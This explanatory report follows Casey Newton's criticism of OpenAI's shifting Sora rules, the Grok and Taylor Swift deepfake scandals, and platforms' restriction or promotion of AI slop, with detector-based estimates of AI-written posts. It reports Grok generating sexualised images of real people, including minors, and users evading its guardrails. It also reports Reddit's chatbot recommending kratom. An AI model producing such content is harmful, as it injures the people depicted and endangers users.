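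OpenAI's other protections were mostly automatic. Software checked the prompt, then the frames and speech of the finished video, and later scanned the feed. Human reviewers focused on the worst harms. Every video carried a C2PA record of its origin, and many had a moving watermark with the creator's name. OpenAI also had search tools to trace clips back to Sora. It tried to block videos of public figures unless they had set up their own characters. The company gives no figures for how often these protections failed.

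By then OpenAI had loosened one rule, letting users turn uploaded photos of family and friends into videos. A cameo had required the person to sit in front of the camera, but for these videos the uploader only had to declare that the people shown had agreed. OpenAI applied stricter limits to the videos and always watermarked them when users shared them.

### "Chaos is in"

Newton criticized the rules in Platformer's *OpenAI’s chaotic Sora policies are a sign of the times* (2025), published on the day of the Cranston statement. Its summary reads, "Principle-based content moderation is out. Chaos is in." In a post about the column, Newton wrote that OpenAI was "flailing" and had once again harmed its own reputation by rushing out a product. He found this worrying as AI tools became more powerful.

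He and Kevin Roose returned to the subject later that week in Hard Fork's *Celebrities Fight Sora + Amazon’s Secret Automation Plans* (2025). The hosts traced the pattern to OpenAI's dispute with Scarlett Johansson over ChatGPT's voice mode. They saw the launch as a land grab, much like YouTube's early tolerance of pirated video. They also argued that Sora's main use was to show people doing things they wouldn't ordinarily do, so OpenAI could hardly be surprised when users made such videos of King.

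In July, Newton had described what he meant by principles in Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025). He had just been to TrustCon, the annual conference for trust and safety workers. Ten years earlier, he wrote, platforms were proud of legal and policy teams built to withstand pressure from authoritarian governments. Meta and Microsoft publicly committed to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. Google pledged in 2018 not to use AI for technologies that violated human rights, and Meta set up an independent Oversight Board to protect freedom of expression. Newton granted that the board was a PR move, "but not only a PR move".

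Newton thought that this idealism had given way to "a dull compliance regime". He blamed pressure from American conservatives and Elon Musk's example at X, but also the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022. He argued that the act, by putting human rights principles into law, turned them into boxes for lawyers to check. In the United States, where the law requires much less, platforms could relax. He had waited more than half a year for one leader in the field to protest publicly, and to outsiders the silence looked like "unilateral surrender".

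Few Platformer columns had drawn so many replies, and Newton devoted his next one, *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025), to them. Some agreed with him. Matheus Bevilacqua, who had worked at Uber and Zoom, said companies used to ask how to prevent harm but now often asked for the minimum that would avoid a fine.

Others were furious. They said executives had made these decisions and Newton was attacking less powerful people who could lose their jobs and find nobody else hiring. Several mentioned Yoel Roth, who suffered terrifying harassment after he quit as Twitter's head of trust and safety. Chris Roberts, a leader in the field, argued that the work succeeds only behind the scenes, where staff write enforcement guidance and push for users' safety.

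The strongest reply to Newton's argument came from a worker at a large platform, who said that the European law raises minimum standards without preventing companies from exceeding them. "The idealism you eulogize did not work. Full stop," the worker wrote. A law at least gets something done when companies lose interest. Newton thanked his critics and said they had added a lot of nuance to his understanding, but he didn't say whether he accepted this point. The debate continued without him, and in September Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, found a sense of crisis in the field and little consensus about what to do.

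OpenAI changed Sora's rules after complaints from an estate, an actor, a union and talent agencies, so the people who got results were mostly those with enough influence to be heard. These events fit neither the idealism nor the compliance that Newton had described.

### Was fast correction good enough?

OpenAI's defenders would say that companies learn this way. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the team argued for releasing the technology early so society could adapt and settle on norms before much more capable simulations of people arrived. Altman told users to expect "a very high rate of change", according to NPR's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal'* (2025). A former OpenAI engineer told NPR that someone else would have released such an app if OpenAI hadn't.

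This view has some merit. OpenAI dropped its copyright rule within days, stopped the King videos in a little over two weeks and dealt with Cranston's complaint in about three. By the end of October its rules were more coherent than at launch. Living people decided how their own likenesses were used, families could object on behalf of the dead, and rightsholders had a say over their characters.

OpenAI's quick corrections would be a better defense if it hadn't foreseen the problems. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami Law Review, points out that OpenAI had listed misuse of people's likenesses and harmful deepfakes as risks in its own system card, the safety document it publishes with a model. According to the Hard Fork discussion, the company had also reportedly told talent agencies shortly before the launch that they would have to opt out. That suggests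 OpenAI had thought about permission and decided to leave the work to others. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, said it wasn't feasible for rightsholders to find every use of their material.

The corrections also left gaps. NPR found that Sora had become stricter about celebrities but would still show someone being arrested or wearing a Nazi uniform. Rules about likeness can't do much about a convincing video of a person who doesn't exist. WBUR (2025) described a fake news interview about food stamps made with Sora 2, and said that Fox News had at first covered some such videos as real.

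Newton's verdict therefore seems right about copyrighted characters and dead people, where OpenAI replaced its original principle under pressure. It seems too harsh about living people, because OpenAI's rule for them was sound from the first day and OpenAI kept it, though it enforced the rule badly. Newton's partner works for one of OpenAI's competitors, but most of the evidence for Newton's criticism comes from OpenAI's own reversals.

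A few months later, Newton was himself subject to an opt-out rule. The writing assistant Grammarly had made him one of the "experts" behind its AI-generated advice without asking him. The company told him that experts could opt out. In Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, he asked how different this was from what every other AI company was doing. Grammarly dropped the feature after a class-action lawsuit.

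### Harassment on X, from Taylor Swift to Grok

Sora at least had a consent rule, even if it could be broken. Newton had been writing since January 2024 about sexualised images of people who hadn't consented to them. That month, explicit AI-generated pictures of Taylor Swift flooded X, and a single post got more than 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before X removed it. In Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, Newton wondered whether it was too early to say that generative AI had, on balance, been bad for the internet. The pictures alarmed him much more than election deepfakes had two weeks before.

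Newton thought several parties were to blame. Musk had dismantled the teams at X that might have stopped the images. Members of a Telegram group devoted to abusive pictures of women had shared them first, and Microsoft's free image generator had apparently made them. Newton thought the technology was possibly the most important part of the story, because such tools were getting easier to obtain whatever any one platform did. He stressed that most victims would not be famous. Researchers had warned for years that harassment would be the main abuse of this technology, but only ten states had passed laws about deepfakes, and he had little hope that Congress would act. The federal Take It Down Act became law sixteen months later, but it gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images.

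The next big scandal came before that deadline, in the first days of January 2026. Users discovered that Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI had built into X, would produce sexualised images of real people, including minors. Lindsey Choo reported in Platformer that officials in the European Union, Britain, France and India had quickly condemned the images or demanded action. Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, then went back to posting about Grok's image features.

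In 2024 Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within hours. Grok's operators took two weeks to add guardrails, according to Lawfare, and some users could still get around them. Newton had expected the next wave of images to come from a free, open-source tool, but it came from a leading AI company. The same man controlled both the image generator and the social network where the images spread.

According to the summary of Newton's column on the scandal, Platformer's *Grok gets blocked*, a handful of foreign governments had, more than a week in, found the strength to do what Apple, Google and the United States would not. Malaysia and Indonesia were among them. X then said it would stop Grok from making images of people in revealing clothing where such images are illegal. One of Newton's next newsletters ran an item headlined "Grok caves", which was generous to Musk, because the separate Grok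 Imagine app was still producing explicit images, as PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* reported.

Newton was largely right about the US government. At the time, Lawfare could find only one American law enforcement action, an investigation by California's attorney general, while the State Department was threatening Britain over its response. Another Lawfare article reported that federal agencies kept adopting Grok as allied countries investigated it.

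Newton was less right about Apple, though he couldn't have known it. Three Democratic senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and neither company had answered publicly. But Apple later told senators in a letter that it had contacted the developers in January and demanded a plan for better moderation. The Slop, a small news site summarising NBC News' report on the letter, says Apple had privately threatened to remove Grok. The Economist's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI is under fire for nude deepfakes* had argued that the real power to discipline the chatbot lay outside governments. Apple evidently had some of that power and used it privately, and Grok stayed in the store.

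## Why do some platforms restrict AI slop while others promote it?

Hardly anyone defended the Grok images. Platforms are more divided over AI material that harms no specific person, because many people watch it and some companies hope to make money from it.

### OpenAI turns towards Facebook's business

In a Search Engine interview two days after Sora's launch, Newton told PJ Vogt that he attributed OpenAI's interest in a video feed to the company's "Facebookification." OpenAI had begun mostly as a group of researchers working out how to build language models. As it became perhaps the hottest startup in Silicon Valley, it attracted people from larger companies, including Meta. Fidji Simo, its new chief executive of applications, had run Instacart, but had spent almost her entire career before that at Facebook, working on feeds and the advertising in them. By a count Newton had discussed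 on Hard Fork, about 700 people at OpenAI used to work at Facebook, though he didn't think they all wanted to rebuild Facebook.

OpenAI's products were better evidence of its intentions than a head count. The week before Sora, it had released Pulse, a personalised feed inside ChatGPT that might offer news, a short meditation between meetings or a side dish for the weekend's dinner. Newton basically liked the idea, but he noticed that Pulse also gave people something to check every day, could send notifications and had an obvious place for ads. In the same week as Sora, OpenAI began letting people buy products inside ChatGPT. Only months earlier, amid concern that the chatbot could encourage delusions, the company had written that it wanted people to get things done with ChatGPT and then stop using it. Newton thought OpenAI was now seeking more of people's time.

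He attributed the change mainly to the cost of computing. In Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*, which he wrote on the day of the interview, Newton reported that many commentators saw the app as a betrayal of OpenAI's mission to build artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity. One contrasted Altman's recent talk of needing trillions of dollars to cure cancer with the launch of "AI slop videos". Altman replied that OpenAI needed the capital mostly for AI that can do science, and that it put almost all its research effort into general intelligence. He wrote that it was also nice to make people smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need".

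Altman's reply didn't mention that generating video for millions of people uses a great deal of the computing that the app was supposed to help pay for. Demand looked strong in the first week, though. Outside estimates put downloads at about 164,000 in two days, even though users needed a scarce invitation. Sora was third in the US App Store when Newton wrote, and first the next day. But complaints about slop were the largest group of replies to OpenAI's announcement on X, and the most-liked one read "Finally, pure slop."

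Meta had rushed out Vibes, its own feed of AI video, a week before Sora. Newton thought Vibes was the worse of the two because his friends and family weren't in it. He called it "Cocomelon for adults", after the cartoons that hold toddlers' attention, and described a video of someone climbing into a bed made of cookies. He sympathised with people his age who despised such videos, but he warned Vogt against concluding that the craze would fade on its own, because when he looked into the numbers, they were "crazy popular".

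### The backlash, step by step

Two weeks later, on 16 October 2025, Newton wrote about the platforms that were pulling back from AI slop. His reasoning in Platformer's *How platforms are handling the slop backlash* is spread over several cases, but it forms one argument.

Some slop has an audience. Newton pointed to a clip of a knife slicing through glass pancakes and waffles that had 3 million views, and presumably not all of those viewers disliked it. Most platforms want people to spend more time on them, so a cheap, abundant supply of compelling material is attractive. But as the supply grows, users find less of what they came for and begin to distrust the service, and people who make things themselves have less reason to post. A platform facing this will therefore try to limit slop without banning it, since part of its audience enjoys it.

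Pinterest is the best example of a platform restricting AI slop. It had started labelling AI images earlier that year, and on the day of the column it let users see fewer of them in their recommendations, though not remove them entirely. Users had complained all year that the site was getting worse. Many of them go there to find things they can buy and use, and they can't buy a chair that exists only in an AI image. Newton also thought that creators might lose interest in posting real photographs. This was a reasonable guess, but he gave no figures for creators leaving or posting less.

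Spotify restricted AI music under pressure from the music business. Tools such as Suno and Udio can produce a passable song in seconds, sometimes in a voice much like a star's. A fake collaboration between Bad Bunny, Justin Bieber and Daddy Yankee had briefly charted. Newton cited Laura Rodríguez Salamanca's reporting for Rest of World that AI music was taking streaming income from artists in Latin America. Spotify said it had removed 75 million spam tracks in a year. It also introduced stricter impersonation rules, a spam filter and a way for musicians to voluntarily disclose their use of AI.

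On the day Newton wrote, Spotify also announced that it would develop "responsible" AI products with the major record labels. It seemed to be planning tools that would let fans generate music from the work of artists who opted in. The two policies are compatible if Spotify's main concern is who gets paid. Neither depends much on whether listeners dislike AI music. Newton himself admitted that he'd had one AI-assisted parody song in his head all year.

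Reddit fits the argument less well. Its chatbot, Reddit Answers, had recommended kratom, a drug illegal in some American states, for pain. Newton also mentioned a suggestion of heroin in a family medicine forum, though his sentence attributes it to a user, not the chatbot. The forum's moderators couldn't turn Reddit Answers off, and Reddit responded by keeping it away from sensitive topics. Newton presented this as a platform inflicting slop on itself, but the problem was that a product gave dangerous advice, which would have been just as serious if it had happened once in a forum otherwise free of slop.

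Pinterest and Spotify both depend on something AI can crowd out, such as pictures of real objects or musicians who expect royalties. Vibes had no human creators to drive away. This partly explains why some platforms restrict AI slop while others promote it, but it doesn't show whether people would stay with a feed that contained only AI content.

### Thompson's defence and Sora's decline

Ben Thompson, who analyses the technology business in his newsletter Stratechery, explained in *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* how he had changed his mind about Vibes and Sora. At first he liked Meta's Vibes, which he found calming, and considered Sora a "parlor trick". He had relied on an old rule of thumb that 90% of people online only consume, 9% edit or share and 1% create, and he thought Meta was serving the 90%. Then far more people chose Sora, and those who loved it told him they were spending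 hours making videos. He began to wonder whether so few people create because they don't want to or because it has always been difficult.

Thompson answered with a short history of communication. Writing let ideas travel without the people who had them, printing made copies cheap, and the internet made distribution free. The remaining obstacle was turning an idea into a finished work, and AI was removing it. He expected much of the result to be terrible, but argued that more material would include more good material, even if the good share was tiny. He also argued that AI was giving a creative outlet to people without the time or skill to make videos. Established creators, himself included, found it easy to object because they already had an outlet.

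Thompson's view of ordinary social networks was closer to Newton's than this suggests. He thought slop was annoying partly because some of it had become good enough that viewers had to keep checking whether what they saw was real. They don't have to check in a feed that is openly all AI. He could imagine users resenting a mixture of AI and human posts, which would be a problem for Meta because it had responded to Snapchat and TikTok by copying their formats into Instagram.

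They differed more about Sora's prospects. Thompson thought Instagram's move away from friends' posts had left room for an app built around them. Newton doubted that cameos could support a whole network. He told Vogt that "by default every social network dies" and that the few survivors had usually found an influential community with a reason to stay.

Two weeks after its launch, Sora was still the most downloaded free app in the US App Store, though Newton reported that some AI insiders already found its videos alike. By the new year its growth was fading, even though OpenAI had been expanding into new countries. Estimated downloads fell from 2.1 million in January to 1.4 million in February, and had reached 1.1 million for March around the time the closure was announced. The decline had slowed, since the March pace was roughly the same as February's, but a new social network needs to grow.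 *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put daily users at under half of an earlier peak of about a million.

Thompson's theory explains the first weeks better than the months that followed. People who enjoy making videos of themselves don't necessarily come back to watch other people's, and they can send their own to a group chat without using the feed.

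OpenAI's closure of Sora doesn't show that people had lost interest in it. The company announced the decision on 24 March 2026 in a brief farewell message on social media, AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported. In a statement quoted in TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*, a spokesperson explained that demand for computing was growing, the company was narrowing its focus, and the Sora researchers would work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics. A week earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), Simo had told employees to pause all "side quests" and concentrate on productive uses such as coding.

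Outsiders offered other explanations, most of which add to OpenAI's account rather than contradict it:

- Axios connected the decision to a possible stock market listing, which made unprofitable and energy-hungry products the likeliest to go.
- Siegler, a technology writer who had been an early Sora enthusiast, also blamed OpenAI's alarm at Anthropic's success with business customers.
- Sharp and Thompson, on their podcast Sharp Tech, discussed copyright battles that may have sealed the app's fate. Sharp wrote that it had taken over the world "for about two weeks".
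- Fast Company Middle East carried the argument that Sora was probably never going to work as a social network, because such apps need at least a pretence of reality.

Estimates of what Sora cost vary widely. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives reported losses of about $1 million a day, whereas Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day to make users' videos. The first figure measures losses and the second spending, and neither came from OpenAI, though an executive there had called the economics "currently completely unsustainable". The closure also ended a partnership with Disney, which had agreed to license its characters for Sora and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), the deal was entirely in stock warrants, with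 no cash licensing fee.

That July, Altman said he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and had once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. The headline of *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) claims that OpenAI killed Sora "for the same reason", but the article's summary gives the usual explanation, that Sora used too much computing power.

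Newton does not appear to have commented at length on Sora's closure, and his doubts in the Vogt interview are the closest thing to a verdict. The closure complicates his idea of Facebookification. Simo, his main example of Facebook's influence, was the executive who ended OpenAI's side projects. OpenAI also pulled back from handling purchases in ChatGPT, another of his examples, on the day it gave up Sora. His account of the motive has held up better. Altman had defended Sora partly as a way to pay for computing, and OpenAI closed it six months later to free up computing for other uses.

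### Limits without bans

Newton wrote about this split again in 2026, in Platformer's *Notes on the third era of slop*. Its summary reads, "Some platforms are turning against AI-generated content. Others are embracing it. What gives?"

In August, Snapchat changed Spotlight, its short-video feed, to favour human-made material and stop recommending videos made entirely with AI (Hutchinson, 2026, *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI slop*). LinkedIn added an option to report a post because it "seems like AI slop", which 404 Media found in its own tests (*LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button*). By 25 August a million people had clicked it, according to the headline in Fortune (2026). EMARKETER's *Snapchat and LinkedIn curb AI slop as original content gains feed value* adds that Substack, which hosts newsletters, had introduced an AI detection tool, and that Reddit had begun removing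 spam written to influence the answers of AI search engines.

These measures mostly follow the pattern Newton described in 2025. Snapchat's rule covers recommending, rather than posting, videos that are entirely AI-generated, and LinkedIn's button collects complaints.

Hutchinson (2026) observed in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* that the companies have also kept encouraging people to use AI. LinkedIn spent years offering a "Write with AI" button, later renamed "Enhance post", before an executive announced in May 2026 that the company would detect AI-generated posts and show them to fewer people. The same platform can therefore both promote and restrict AI content, because it can offer a tool that makes posting easier in order to get more posts, then have to protect readers from the results.

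### How much of the feed is AI?

The most detailed public counts come from companies that sell AI detection software, which have a commercial interest in finding a lot of AI content. In July 2026, Max Spero, chief executive of the detection company Pangram, published *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, an analysis of 1,002,627 posts. Spero wrote that the posts came from the scans of people who had installed Pangram's browser extension since late April and agreed to share their results. The extension scans posts of more than 50 words that its users come across on LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. Pangram's software classified 13.8% of the posts as AI. LinkedIn supplied about a third of all the posts and 62% of those flagged.

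Pangram's competitor GPTZero published its own figures in December. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Mangla and Cui, 2026) used scans from GPTZero's extension, which also covers Facebook and YouTube. The table compares its results with Pangram's for posts over 250 words. Pangram's figures for Medium and X are as quoted in *As social networks fill up with AI slop*, and those for Substack and Reddit come from 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*.

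| Platform | Pangram: longer posts flagged as fully AI, April–July 2026 | GPTZero: posts flagged as AI, July–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 31% | – |
| X | 29% | 13% |
| Facebook | – | 25% |
| Substack | about 10% | – |
| Reddit | about 10% | about 5% |
| YouTube | – | about 5% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because both companies found more AI in longer posts and GPTZero's figures include shorter ones. LinkedIn has the highest rate in both. Reddit's rate is low largely because Pangram judged 98.1% of its replies to be human; it classified 11.6% of the posts that start a discussion as AI. Spero was surprised that people were more willing to let AI write for them under their real names, in front of colleagues, than on casual or anonymous sites.

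Pangram puts its false alarm rate at about one in 10,000. Even if the true rate were many times higher, it would not explain a figure of 41%. A bigger uncertainty is whether people who install such software see typical feeds. Spero told 404 Media that his numbers were probably a lower bound, since people who care about slop are more likely to block accounts that post it. 404 Media disclosed that Pangram had once advertised with it. The numbers could also be too high, because people may install a detector when their feeds are unusually full of AI content.

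The counts also cover more than slop. If an engineer thinks a post through and then asks a chatbot to write it up, the result isn't necessarily low-effort material produced in bulk. Pangram counted only text, whereas Newton's argument began with images, music and video. PPC Land cites research in which 21% of the YouTube Shorts shown to new users were AI slop.

None of this shows whether slop is making users trust platforms less, which is the premise of Newton's argument that most needs evidence. James Noll, a software engineer in Manchester, told Bloomberg (*AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown*, 2026) that he won't open posts that his AI detector flags. But he may not be a typical user, since AI writing annoys him enough that he installed a detector, and he was still scrolling through LinkedIn.

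The same article reports that AI's share of the LinkedIn posts GPTZero scanned rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July. LinkedIn announced its crackdown only in May, so that rise is a poor test of whether it worked. Mangla and Cui's figure for July to October is a better test. Because the extension scans posts that people see, successful down-ranking should have reduced the share, but it was also 42%. LinkedIn may have stopped the share from rising further, or the mix of people using the extension may have changed, but the figures show no sign of a fall.
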